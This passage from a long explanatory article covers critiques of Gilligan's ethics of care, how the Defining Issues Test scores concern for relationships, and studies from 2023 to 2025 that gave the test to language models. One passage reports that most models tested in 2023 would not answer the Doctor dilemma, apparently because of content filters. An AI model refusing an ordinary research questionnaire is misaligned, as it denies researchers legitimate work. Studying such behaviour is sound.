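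Caring for someone can also mean honouring their rights. A daughter may badly want her father to have an operation but respect his refusal, partly because she cares about him. Friedman thought the more useful contrast was between commitment to particular people and commitment to general principles. A person can start from either commitment and consider both needs and rights.

Gilligan could accept much of this, since her own highest level depends on an idea of equal rights. But Friedman's argument rules out the simplest version of the two voices, in which justice applies to public life and care to the home.

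Care therefore looks like a distinct part of morality, but not a complete alternative to justice. People can weigh both in the same decision, and either can go wrong without the other. A person could understand every principle on Kohlberg's scale and still be bad at working out what a particular child needs, which supports Gilligan's complaint that his test left something out.

### Race, class and subordinate status

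Several of Gilligan's critics accepted that the moral reasoning she described was real but doubted that gender explained it. In *The Culture of Gender* (1986), the anthropologist Carol Stack drew on her interviews with Black Americans who had moved back from cities in the Northeast to the rural South. Both men and women described strong ties to their families and home places. They spoke of helping those who had helped them, commitment to kin and community, and a morality of responsibility.

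Stack saw this as a different pattern of moral development from the one Gilligan had described. Black women and men in the rural South had similar jobs and material rewards, and Stack suggested that economic hardship had made their views of themselves and of morality more alike. Gilligan had drawn her model mainly from white, middle-class women, so she could not tell how much gender mattered for anyone else.

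Stack called her analysis preliminary. She had collected the life histories for a study of migration, using different methods from Gilligan's, and gave no figures for how many people reasoned in each way. People who moved back to be near their families may also have valued kinship more than those who stayed away. Still, her interviews are a serious problem for the view that care is women's morality in general, because the men she met talked about responsibility in much the same way as the women.

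In *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, the political scientist Joan Tronto (1987) suggested more broadly that people may speak in the care voice because of their subordinate position in society. She pointed to Robert Coles's interviews with Mexican American, Inuit and Native American children, who criticised white people for not caring enough about others or the earth, and to John Langston Gwaltney's interviews with Black Americans. She acknowledged that this evidence was circumstantial.

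Tronto also saw a tactical danger in calling care a women's morality. If people already treat men's views as the norm, they can easily dismiss a separate morality for women as a lesser one. And she thought care needed a fuller theory, because people who look after only those close to them may neglect everyone else.

Low status could encourage care reasoning in at least two ways. People with little power have good reason to watch others' moods and needs closely. They also do much of society's cleaning, nursing and child-rearing, and may learn to care through that work. On the second account, privileged men miss out on part of a moral education.

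However, subordinate groups also appeal to rights. Black Americans in the civil rights movement demanded equal rights under the law, and so did the women's movement. People who cannot count on the goodwill of the powerful have especially strong reasons to want rights. Tronto's proposal is therefore more plausible as an account of how people treat those they depend on or look after than of their whole moral outlook.

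### The care levels as ways of coping

In *The Liberation of Caring* (1990), the philosopher Bill Puka applied a similar idea to Gilligan's three levels, proposing that they are mainly strategies for coping with sexism. In his account, a woman at level 1 protects herself because someone has hurt or abandoned her. At level 2, she serves the people who have power over her, hoping for approval and support. At level 3, she pursues her own interests where she safely can and complies where she must.

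Puka took his evidence from Gilligan's own book. She had based her levels of care reasoning on women in a crisis, many of them afraid of losing a lover. Lisa, a fifteen-year-old, continued her pregnancy because her boyfriend did not want an abortion, and then he left her. Another, Betty, became pregnant after giving in to a boyfriend she believed would otherwise break up with her. Puka also relied on the cases in which women regressed instead of advancing.

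Some women changed in an order that fits Puka's reading better than a fixed sequence. Several turned to self-protection after trying to please a man and being hurt, so level 2 came before level 1. Puka compared the levels with the behaviour of prisoners, who may protect themselves, try to please those in charge, or look for small areas of freedom. He noted that even at level 3, the women said little about changing unfair institutions or acting together with other women.

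In later work with Skoe's Ethic of Care Interview, men did about as well as women. This gives Gilligan a partial reply, because the result would be surprising if the levels were only responses to sexism. Puka did not go that far, and he accepted that the women gained real moral insight. People can learn something true about care even in bad circumstances.

### Separate spheres

Two other critics thought Gilligan had mistaken a historical arrangement for a more permanent one. The philosopher Linda Nicholson (1983), in *Women, Morality, and History*, traced modern ideas of masculinity and femininity to changes in Western Europe from the seventeenth century on. The family became a private place of affection, while states and markets increasingly ran on impersonal rules. Middle-class women belonged to the family and their husbands to the world of states and markets, and people came to see the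 habits each setting required as natural to the sex that occupied it.

This history could explain Kohlberg's findings as well as Gilligan's. Children in modern societies grow up in families and then go to schools and workplaces that operate by general rules, so they tend to move from particular relationships towards abstract principles, and seldom the other way. Finding the same order of stages in many countries therefore does not show that the later stages are better.

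Nicholson thought Gilligan had repeated Kohlberg's mistake by ranking her own levels. A poor woman who puts survival first may be responding sensibly to her situation, while the balance between self and others at level 3 suits the life of a Western professional. Nicholson concluded that Gilligan's scheme could be as biased against poor, non-white and non-Western women as Kohlberg's was, "only now minus the sexism". Gilligan could reply that a woman who believes her own needs don't count is mistaken in any century, even if her circumstances explain the belief.

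The historian Linda Kerber (1986), in *Some Cautionary Words for Historians*, likened Gilligan's argument about women and care to the nineteenth-century belief in "separate spheres", which held that women were naturally suited to nurture and the home. Some campaigners for women's votes used this belief to support their cause, promising that women would clean up the streets and end child labour and war. But once women could vote, most voted according to the interests of their race and class.

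Kerber also pointed to women who showed little care for people outside their own group. In Germany, the feminist movement deserted its Jewish members, and the organisation of women doctors expelled Jewish colleagues and supported Nazi eugenics. She warned that Gilligan's readers could conclude that women are caring by nature, although much of the difference between men and women might come from growing up in a society that gives them different work.

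In her 1986 reply to critics, Gilligan said that she deplored any use of her work to justify oppression, but did not think that setting aside their own concerns empowered women. She also had an answer in her theory, which treated self-sacrifice as a stage to grow out of. But Kerber had warned about how people would use the book, and readers who wanted to believe that women are naturally gentle could find support in it.

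Friedman added that the link between women and care seems obvious partly because people expect women to be caring and men to be fair, and judge each sex by those standards. They may then notice the examples that fit and overlook the rest, so the stereotype could survive even if men and women reasoned alike.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations about who will reason in terms of care.

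| Explanation | Who should use care most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early attachment (Chodorow, Gilligan) | Women whose mothers did most of the child-rearing, whatever work they do as adults | An equally large sex difference among people whose fathers shared the child-rearing |
| Close personal relationships (Nunner-Winkler) | Anyone who deals mainly with family, friends and neighbours | A sex difference between men and women with similar relationships |
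| Shared hardship (Stack) | Poor women and men in close-knit communities, about equally | A large sex difference within those communities |
| Subordinate status (Tronto) | Women and men in low-status groups, with privileged men using it least | Low-status men who use care no more than privileged men |
| Coping with sexism (Puka) | Women who depend on men with power over them, moving between levels as their situation changes | Steady progress through the levels among people who face no such pressure |
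| Separate spheres (Nicholson, Kerber) | Women confined to the home in societies that separate it from public life | The same sex difference among people with similar public roles |

Studies of care and justice offer only limited help in choosing between explanations of why people use care reasoning. Researchers mostly tested North American students and other well-educated people, so they could seldom compare low-status men with high-status women. But Wark found that students' use of care reasoning on Kohlberg's dilemmas barely predicted their use of it on personal conflicts. If early childhood had given people a settled outlook, they should have been more consistent. The inconsistency favours explanations based on people's current relationships and problems, though it does not show which features of those relationships and problems matter.

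Researchers could separate the effects of low status from those of caring work by studying people who have one without the other, such as male paediatricians and women who drive lorries for low pay. Mothers are also useful to study, because they both have power over their children and look after them. If Hare-Mustin is right about power, mothers should appeal mainly to rules with their children, but if people learn care by looking after others, mothers should talk mainly about what the children need.

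### From a different voice to a human voice

Gilligan's later writing moves towards social explanations. In her 1982 book, she said she made no claims about the origins of the difference she described or how it varied across cultures, though she drew on Chodorow's account of childhood. By 2011, she wrote that care is a feminine ethic "within a patriarchal framework" but a human ethic within a democratic one.

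Gilligan made this the theme of *In a Human Voice* (2023). In a passage quoted in *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc*, she writes that the different voice "is in fact a human voice" and that "the voice it differs from is a patriarchal voice". She uses "patriarchy" to mean a social order that divides human qualities into masculine and feminine and ranks one above the other. According to a review in the New Statesman (2023), she now calls her description of care ethics as feminine "a problem".

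The Inamori Foundation still linked care with women when it awarded Gilligan the Kyoto Prize in 2025. Its citation, Kyoto Prize's *Carol Gilligan* (2025), describes women as more likely than men to put human connections first, but also credits her with criticising patriarchy for treating the different voice as solely feminine. In a statement published when the Kyoto Prize (2025) was announced, Gilligan welcomed the recognition for bringing women's and girls' voices "into the human conversation". The abstract of her lecture, in the programme of the Kyoto Prize (2025), likewise describes breaking women's silence about morality, so she was still writing about women, though she no longer presented care as belonging to them.

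With the term "human voice," Gilligan restates her 1982 view of who can reason about care, because she had already defined the "different voice" by its theme and not by gender. WBUR's *Psychologist Carol Gilligan revises revolutionary 'different voice' work to include 'human voice'* (2023) therefore exaggerated the change by presenting the human voice as a new theory.

But Gilligan did revise her account of what the voice differs from and why. In 1982 she contrasted care with justice and illustrated the contrast mostly with women and men. Now she contrasts care with patriarchy, which she blames for silencing it in both sexes. She writes that she could not quite see or say this when her work first appeared. Calling care the "human" voice has a drawback, because reasoning about rights is just as human, and Gilligan had argued that mature people need both.

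Gilligan's new explanation differs from Tronto's and Puka's, although all three are about power. Puka thought that subordination teaches women to care in self-sacrificing ways, so he would expect that kind of care to become rarer as men and women became more equal. Gilligan thinks people already have the capacity to care and that patriarchy suppresses it, so she should expect greater equality to make care more common among men. To test this, researchers would have to measure how patriarchal a person's surroundings are independently of how the person reasons. Otherwise they could count a man who talks about care as evidence of the human voice, and a man who doesn't as evidence that patriarchy had suppressed it.

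## The Defining Issues Test and how it scores concern for relationships

In Kohlberg's interview, people could bring up care in their own words, even if raters then placed it at stage 3. The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is a questionnaire with a fixed list of considerations, and women score about as high as men on it. How much care can count toward a DIT score therefore depends on which items about relationships its designers wrote and how they score them.

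### Why Rest replaced the interview

James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published the DIT in 1974. According to Narvaez and Bock (2002), it grew out of research on how well people understand moral arguments. Kohlberg was about to revise his scoring manual and knew how much work an interview took to score. According to *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997), Kohlberg compared the project to alchemy, because measuring moral development with a multiple-choice test seemed as unlikely as turning lead into gold.

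Rest's other motive was his doubt that people can explain their own moral judgments. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, point out that three-year-olds speak their language without being able to state its grammar. Recognising an idea is also easier than producing it. Someone who has forgotten their telephone number from ten years ago may still pick it out of a list of five. Similarly, people who would never produce a postconventional argument in an interview may recognise one in a questionnaire. The DIT does find postconventional thinking more often than the interview does.

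Rest and colleagues also noticed that interviewees tended to sound like the psychologist who reported them. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, and Gilligan's sounded like feminists. This is a fair warning about selective quotation, but a questionnaire has a similar problem because people can choose only from the considerations its designers wrote.

Critics objected that people who only tick boxes might choose a principled item without understanding it. Rest's group checked this with a separate test, in which people read 11 moral arguments and picked the sentence that best summed up each one. Among 140 students from junior high school to graduate school, DIT scores correlated with comprehension at 0.67. Among 96 young adults, who differed less from each other, the correlation was 0.34. High scorers therefore tend to understand moral arguments better, but a high score does not guarantee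 that someone understands them.

### Twelve considerations and the P score

The original DIT has six dilemmas. One is about Heinz, another is about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, and a third is about whether a school principal should stop a controversial student newspaper. For each dilemma, respondents first say what the character should do, or that they can't decide. They then rate 12 considerations on a five-point scale from great importance to none, and rank the four most important.

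Each consideration is a short question that hints at a line of thought without arguing for either choice. Some are deliberately meaningless, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" People who rank several of these highly are probably choosing items because they sound impressive, so researchers discard their questionnaires. Researchers also check whether a person's rankings match their ratings, to catch careless or random answers, such as answer bubbles filled in to form a Christmas tree.

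The P score uses only the rankings. A postconventional item earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and other items earn nothing:

P for one dilemma = 10 × (total points for postconventional items)

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a respondent who ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9, in that order. If only items 12 and 3 are postconventional, item 12 earns 4 points and item 3 earns 2, so P is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The P score for the whole test is the average over all the dilemmas. It cannot exceed 95, because half of the original dilemmas have only three postconventional items, which limits their scores to 90.

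A respondent who ranked items at random would not score zero. If *k* of the 12 items are postconventional, each of the four places has a *k*/12 chance of going to one of them, so the expected score is:

expected P = 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × *k*/12 = 100 × *k*/12

Ranking the 12 items at random gives an average score of 25 when three items are postconventional and 33.3 when four are. The average across the six original dilemmas is about 29. Ninth graders in one of Rest's samples averaged 23, which is below chance, because they preferred the other items. A score near 29 is harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who paid no attention or from someone who thought carefully about all 12 items and found several kinds important.

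### The 1999 revision

By the late 1990s, parts of the test were out of date. One dilemma treated the Vietnam War as a current event, and one item called Asian Americans "Orientals". The revised version, DIT-2, has five new stories. In the story that replaces the Heinz dilemma, Mustaq Singh's family is starving in a village in northern India, and he considers stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it until prices rise. The others concern a reporter with a damaging story about a political candidate, a school board chair who must decide whether to hold a dangerous public meeting, a doctor whose frail patient wants more painkillers, and students protesting against American foreign policy.

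Rest's group gave both versions of the test to 200 people, from ninth graders to graduate students. When scored the same way, the two versions correlated at 0.79, about as high as their reliability allowed. The old checks for careless answers would have discarded 46 of the 200 questionnaires, including more than half of the ninth graders', while the new ones discarded 8. To the researchers' surprise, the new stories improved the results little, and most of the improvement came from the new checks and a new score, N2.

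Kohlberg thought people moved through the stages of moral development one at a time, but Rest's group found that people use several kinds of reasoning at once and gradually rely more on the higher ones. The group also replaced his stages with three schemas, which are general ways of understanding that people build from experience and apply to new situations. The Personal Interests schema combines stages 2 and 3, Maintaining Norms corresponds to stage 4, and the Postconventional schema covers stages 5 and 6.

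Rest's group also stopped basing the top of the scale on Rawls's theory of justice. They defined postconventional thinkers as people who judge laws and customs by ideals that others could share and that are open to criticism. Conservatives, libertarians and liberals can all meet this standard, but someone who claims to know God's will and refuses to debate it does not.

### Relationships as a personal interest

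The Defining Issues Test places most concern for relationships in its Personal Interests schema. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* lists direct advantages to the person acting, keeping other people's approval and "concern for maintaining good relationships" among the considerations this schema covers. *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026), a study of four chatbots, describes the schema similarly. In the famine story, which Rest and colleagues printed as a sample, one such item is whether theft isn't simply what one would expect from a father who loves his family.

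Kohlberg placed concern for relationships a level above self-interest, but the Defining Issues Test combines the two in one category. Bebeau, in *Defining Issues Test (DIT and DIT-2)*, calls this category "preconventional", Kohlberg's name for stages 1 and 2. Rest's group combined the two on statistical grounds. Adolescents and adults tended to respond to items from both in the same way, and nearly all regarded both as ways of thinking they had outgrown. The researchers left open whether the two are separate in younger children, who cannot take the test because it requires the reading level of a 12-year-old.

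When adults give the question about the loving father a low rating, they may be rejecting a weak argument about care rather than care itself. The question excuses theft as a natural result of strong feeling. A woman at Gilligan's highest level might rate it low and still think hard about what Mustaq owes his family, how they would manage if he went to jail, and whether the rich man would listen to him. None of the story's items ask about these things.

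An invented example shows how putting a relationship first affects the P score. A teacher discovers that a colleague and close friend has secretly raised a pupil's exam grade. A respondent weighs whether the teacher should report the friend, and ranks the considerations in one of two ways.

| Place | Points | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | Is this fair to every pupil? (postconventional) | How can she be honest and still stand by her friend? (relationship) |
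| Second | 3 | What does the school's code require? (norms) | Is this fair to every pupil? (postconventional) |
| Third | 2 | Do pupils have a right to honest grades? (postconventional) | What does the school's code require? (norms) |
| Fourth | 1 | Would silence weaken the school's authority? (norms) | Do pupils have a right to honest grades? (postconventional) |
| P | | 10 × (4 + 2) = 60 | 10 × (3 + 1) = 40 |

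P falls by 20 points, although the respondent still chooses both postconventional items and keeps them in the same order. It would fall just as far if the new first item were "Could she get into trouble herself?" Both P and the Personal Interests score are therefore the same whether the respondent puts loyalty to a friend or self-interest first.

The effect on P is limited, however. Someone who always ranked a relationship first and postconventional items in the next three places would score 10 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 60 on every dilemma, which is higher than the average graduate student's score. People therefore lose points on P for putting relationships ahead of principles, but they can still score high if they take both seriously.

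N2 also depends on how people rate relationships when they do not rank them among the top four. It came out of a study of 114 dental students who took an ethics course. About half of them gave postconventional items higher priority afterwards. The other half did not, but they gave less weight to items from stages 2 and 3 and more to those from stage 4. Rest and colleagues wanted a score that would treat both changes as progress, so they combined P with the gap between a person's ratings of high and low items:

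unscaled N2 = P + 3 × (H − L) / s

H is the person's average rating of items from stages 5 and 6, L is their average rating of items from stages 2 and 3, and s is the standard deviation of their ratings of all these items. Dividing by s adjusts for people who use only part of the rating scale. The 3 is meant to make the two parts of the formula vary about equally from person to person. This works if P is in points out of 10 per dilemma, but not if it is a percentage, because (H − L)/s stays roughly between −2 and 2. Finally, researchers rescale N2 to give it the same average and spread as P in a reference sample.

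Suppose two respondents, Anna and Ben, both have a P score of 60, or 6 points per dilemma. On a scale where 5 means most important (the printed form of DIT-2 runs the other way), both rate every postconventional item 4 and every self-interest item 1. They differ only on the relationship items, which Anna rates 4 and Ben rates 1. Assume for simplicity that these make up half of the stage 2 and 3 items, and that there are as many high-stage as low-stage items.

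| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| H (stages 5 and 6) | 4 | 4 |
| L (stages 2 and 3) | 2.5 | 1 |
| s | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| (H − L) / s | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Unscaled N2 | 6 + 3.46 = 9.46 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Rescaling would roughly halve this gap, because the two parts of N2 tend to rise together and their sum varies nearly twice as much as P alone. On the final scale, Ben would score about 13 points higher than Anna, even though they agree about every principle and both reject self-interest. The example is extreme because few people rate items so uniformly, but 13 points is more than students typically gain in four years of college.

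Rest's group chose N2 because it produced stronger results than P in their earlier studies. N2 separated education groups better (an effect size of 1.29 against 0.85) and was more sensitive to ethics courses, but it was hardly better at predicting community involvement and similar behaviour (0.41 against 0.38). These results show that people with more education more clearly prefer principled items to those about self-interest and relationships, but not that caring less about relationships is moral progress. Baumrind had raised a similar worry about Kohlberg's interview.

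### The neo-Kohlbergian defence

Rest and his colleagues, who called their approach neo-Kohlbergian, accepted that the DIT leaves out much of morality. They distinguished macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation between strangers, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat each other face to face. People admire loyalty and "dedicated care" in personal relationships, but expect impartiality from public institutions. Rest's group thought Kohlberg's theory was mainly useful for macromorality, and designed the DIT to measure how people think about society's rules.

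The DIT does predict opinions on such matters. In the study of 200 people, N2 correlated at 0.50 with support for civil liberties such as free speech and the rights of accused people. The correlation was about the same after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and political identity. This is evidence against the 1983 claim by the psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues that the test really measures how liberal people are. The control for politics was rough, though, because people only placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

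Care can also count as postconventional if it takes the form of an ideal for society. Rest and colleagues give "engendering caring and intimacy among people" as an example of such an ideal. Someone who thinks every old person should have company could therefore be reasoning at the top of the scale, while someone who thinks first of their own lonely father would not be. Kohlberg had made the same distinction when he scored Richard's principle of love.

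Defenders of the test also argue that women do not score lower than men. *Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest norms, based on 73,740 people who took the DIT-2 between 2011 and 2020. Women scored higher than men on the postconventional items and on N2 at every level of education and in every age group, while men scored higher on Personal Interests. If women had favoured the relationship items strongly enough to lower their scores, men should have scored higher on the postconventional items and N2, and women on Personal Interests.

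This is good evidence that the scoring does not put women at a disadvantage overall. But the Personal Interests score combines items about self-interest with items about relationships, so women could score lower than men if they rated self-interest much lower and relationships somewhat higher. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare men's and women's answers to the relationship items alone. Even if men and women answered these items alike, the test could undervalue care in both.

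The distinction between macromorality and micromorality is a good reason not to treat a DIT score as a measure of someone's whole moral character, but it is a weaker defence of N2. If care for particular people belongs to another part of morality, a neutral score would leave out the relationship items, but N2 falls when people rate them highly. Rest's group could answer that favouring one's own family or friends is a mistake when deciding how society should work. That argument is convincing for the school board chair, who has to be fair to the whole community, but less so for Mustaq, who has to decide what to do about his own hungry family as well as what he thinks of property law.

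### What people usually score

Scores rise with education, which accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in P in samples that range from junior high school students to people with doctorates. The first column of scores below gives the ranges that Tanmay and colleagues report from earlier DIT surveys. The other two columns give averages from the 1999 study, in which the same people took both versions.

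| Education | P, earlier surveys | P, original DIT (1999) | N2, DIT-2 (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school (ninth grade in 1999) | about 20 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Senior high school (new college students in 1999) | about 30 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College (final-year students in 1999) | 40–46 | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate or professional school | 53–63 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Different samples can give quite different averages for the same level of education. Final-year students averaged 33.7 on P in the 1999 study, but 45.8 in a study that followed 263 students through college, up from 35.8 in their first year. The 1999 graduate group consisted of 37 dental students, 13 seminary students and three doctoral students in moral philosophy, so it hardly represents graduate students in general. Gungordu and colleagues found that scores generally rose with education in their much larger sample, but not consistently.

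N2 scores are especially hard to compare across studies because they depend on the sample used for rescaling. In 1997 Rest's group matched N2 to the P scores of a standard sample of 1,115 people. For the comparison in the table, they matched it to the P scores of participants in the 1999 study, which averaged 37.85. The same answers can therefore produce a different N2 in another study, and a score typical of graduate students on one version of the test may not be typical of them on another.

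## Language models take the Defining Issues Test, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began giving the DIT to language models in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The test is convenient because the questions are fixed, the answers are numbers and nobody has to train raters. By 2025 several chatbots had scored as high as graduate students, but results varied widely with the dilemmas, the language and the way researchers asked the questions.

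### ChatGPT on a short version

Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave the behavioural DIT to the free May 2023 version of ChatGPT. This shorter test uses three of the original dilemmas: Heinz, the student newspaper and the escaped prisoner. For each dilemma, the respondent judges a proposed action and then answers eight questions about the most important reason. Each question offers a personal-interest option, a norms option and a postconventional option. The P score here is the percentage of the 24 questions on which the respondent picks the postconventional option.

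ChatGPT picked the postconventional option on 11 of 24 questions, for a score of 45.83. The median among 1,596 undergraduates who took the same test was 50, which put ChatGPT at the 40th percentile. Han suggested, with caveats, that its moral reasoning might be comparable to the undergraduates'. But this was a single trial, and a respondent who picked options at random would score at least as high about one time in seven.

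ChatGPT's written explanations are better evidence that it was not guessing. It defended Heinz's theft on the grounds of preserving life and the newspaper on the grounds of freedom of expression, but recommended reporting the prisoner to uphold the law. Han then gave it Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which moral psychologists treat as a model of postconventional reasoning, and asked for its moral lessons. When Han asked about the prisoner again in light of those lessons, ChatGPT advised against reporting him.

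Han took this as a sign of moral learning. But following instructions would produce the same result, since Han had told ChatGPT to consider the lessons. Han also didn't test a text that praised obeying the law for comparison. The trial does show that earlier text in a conversation can change a model's answer to a DIT dilemma.

### Seven models and nine dilemmas

Tanmay and colleagues at Microsoft ran a much larger study later in 2023. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They used five of the six original DIT dilemmas and wrote four more, partly to cover more cultures and partly to include material that could not have been in the models' training data.

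In one of the new dilemmas, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, and her friend Aisha, who fell ill, asks to be first author. Timmy, a software engineer, must choose between fixing a security bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding. Rajesh can rent a house near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat. The fourth dilemma is whether a country called Auroria should share its clean-energy technology with a poorer, hostile neighbour. Each of the four authors wrote one dilemma with 12 considerations. All four then independently assigned the considerations to Kohlberg's stages, and they reworded any they could not agree on.

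The team dropped the original Doctor dilemma, about giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller, because most of the models would not answer it. They presumed that content filters were responsible. This practical decision means that the scores cover only dilemmas the models would answer.

Language models can favour an option because of its position in a list. To allow for this, Tanmay and colleagues put the 12 considerations in eight different orders and the three decisions in all six possible orders, which made 48 prompts per dilemma. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so most of the variation in a model's answers to one dilemma came from the order.

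GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions, so the team gave it a shorter prompt. Even then it often ranked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, whatever they were about. It averaged 29.84, close to the 30.56 that random rankings would produce. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, the only score within the range of 53 to 63 that the team considered typical of graduate students. The team compared the other five models to college students and average adults.

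PaLM 2 gave no answer to the Prisoner dilemma, so the team also calculated averages without it:

| Model | P score on eight dilemmas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.81 |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 56.44 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 52.85 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.24 |
| ChatGPT (July 2023) | 51.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.48 |
| GPT-3 | 31.20 |
| Random rankings | 31.25 |

On these eight dilemmas, the older ChatGPT also reaches the graduate range, only 2.4 points behind GPT-4. So whether GPT-4 clearly outperformed the other models depends on one dilemma.

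*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, gives separate scores for each dilemma. GPT-4 scored 87.14 out of a possible 90 on the Newspaper dilemma and 30.65 on the Prisoner dilemma, where chance gives 25. It did worse on Rajesh's dilemma (41.22) than ChatGPT (61.46) or Llama 2 (68.57).

All the models did poorly on the Prisoner dilemma and the Webster dilemma, which is about hiring a member of a minority in a prejudiced community. GPT-4 scored about 6 points above chance on each, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored below chance on both. On the Prisoner dilemma the models mostly chose considerations about maintaining norms, and on the Webster dilemma they chose ones from the Personal Interests schema. Yet they all answered that Webster should hire the applicant, so a model can give a decision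 that most people would approve of and still get a low P score.

### The same dilemmas in six languages

Khandelwal and colleagues gave the nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat in Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, and compared the results with those in English. They translated the dilemmas with Google's software, and native speakers who checked the translations suggested changing only a word or two in each. The software then translated the models' answers back into English for scoring.

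| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.2 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 28.8 | not tested |

Scores were lowest in Hindi and Swahili, and GPT-4's scores fell less than those of the other two models. The paper reports ChatGPT's Hindi average as 25.63, but that figure counts a missing dilemma as zero. The table shows the average for the eight dilemmas that have scores, and this average is still below chance. Several of ChatGPT's Hindi scores are exact multiples of ten, as one would expect if only a few of the 48 answers were usable.

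The low scores may reflect poor reading comprehension more than poor moral reasoning. A model that cannot follow a long questionnaire in Hindi will choose items nearly at random, and its P score will move towards what random answers would produce. Llama 2 sometimes answered Swahili and Chinese prompts in English. Khandelwal and colleagues also thought the differences in moral reasoning were related to how much training text the models had in each language.

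The models' decisions also varied by language. GPT-4's answers in Russian differed from its English answers more than its answers in any other language did, although its P scores in Russian and English were only about 2 points apart. The researchers speculated that the models had absorbed the values of the societies where each language is spoken, but they could not test this without access to the training data. They also warned that nine dilemmas were far too few to justify letting a model make real moral decisions.

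### Scores on the DIT-2

All these scores came from the original DIT or adaptations of it. Two later studies used the DIT-2. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, a 2025 preprint, reports results for seven models:

| Model | P | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.10 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.31 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.11 |
| Grok Premium Plus | 48 | 47.98 |
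| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.07 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.53 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.20 |

ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4 have the same P score but differ by more than 8 points on N2. The difference must come from their ratings, where ChatGPT-4o separated postconventional items more sharply from personal-interest ones.

Each model probably took the test only once. All seven P scores are even, which would be unlikely if they were averages of several runs. A single run over five dilemmas always produces an even P score, because the score is the average of five multiples of ten, one from each dilemma.

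In the last week of August 2025, Han and Chua repeated the test, giving the DIT-2 ten times each to Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. They used separate prompts for the decision, the ratings and the rankings in each story, so a full run took 15 prompts. Their averages include the story about the doctor and the frail patient, a problem much like the one most models had refused to discuss in 2023.

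| Chatbot | Personal Interests | Maintaining Norms | P | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.84 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.71 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.94 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.25 |

In every run, the chatbots fell into the highest of the DIT-2's seven types, "postconventional–consolidated", which means they clearly preferred postconventional items to the rest. Han and Chua write at one point that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than the two Claude models on Personal Interests, but their figures show the opposite, with ChatGPT 5 scoring lowest of the four chatbots.

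ChatGPT 5 scored 4.4 points higher on P than the older ChatGPT 4o, but Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points lower than the older Claude 4. Han and Chua suggested that more frequent alignment adjustments had lowered Claude 4.1's score, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

The chatbots also seem to have passed the test's check for meaningless items, which are written to sound impressive. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, a study that used a Norwegian translation of the DIT-2, a score above 8 on these items can be grounds for excluding someone. The three schema scores in Han and Chua's table add up to 100 for each chatbot, which leaves no points for ranking meaningless items in the top four. Choosing such items therefore does not explain the high scores.

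These seem to be the newest DIT results published by early December 2026. Developers have released several generations of models since these tests, so the 2023 and 2024 scores are mainly of historical interest, and even the August 2025 scores do not describe current systems.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

A model may do well on a published test because its training data included the questions or discussions of the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The full DIT has to be bought, but the Heinz dilemma appears in many textbooks and web pages, usually with an explanation of which replies belong to the higher stages.

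Tanmay and colleagues wrote their new dilemmas to guard against this. If the models had relied on remembered questions, they should have done better on the original dilemmas. Averaging the English scores for each set gives the following comparison:

| | Five original dilemmas | Four new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| ChatGPT (July 2023) | 39.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 38.4 | 62.0 |
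| Random rankings | 28.3 | 33.3 |

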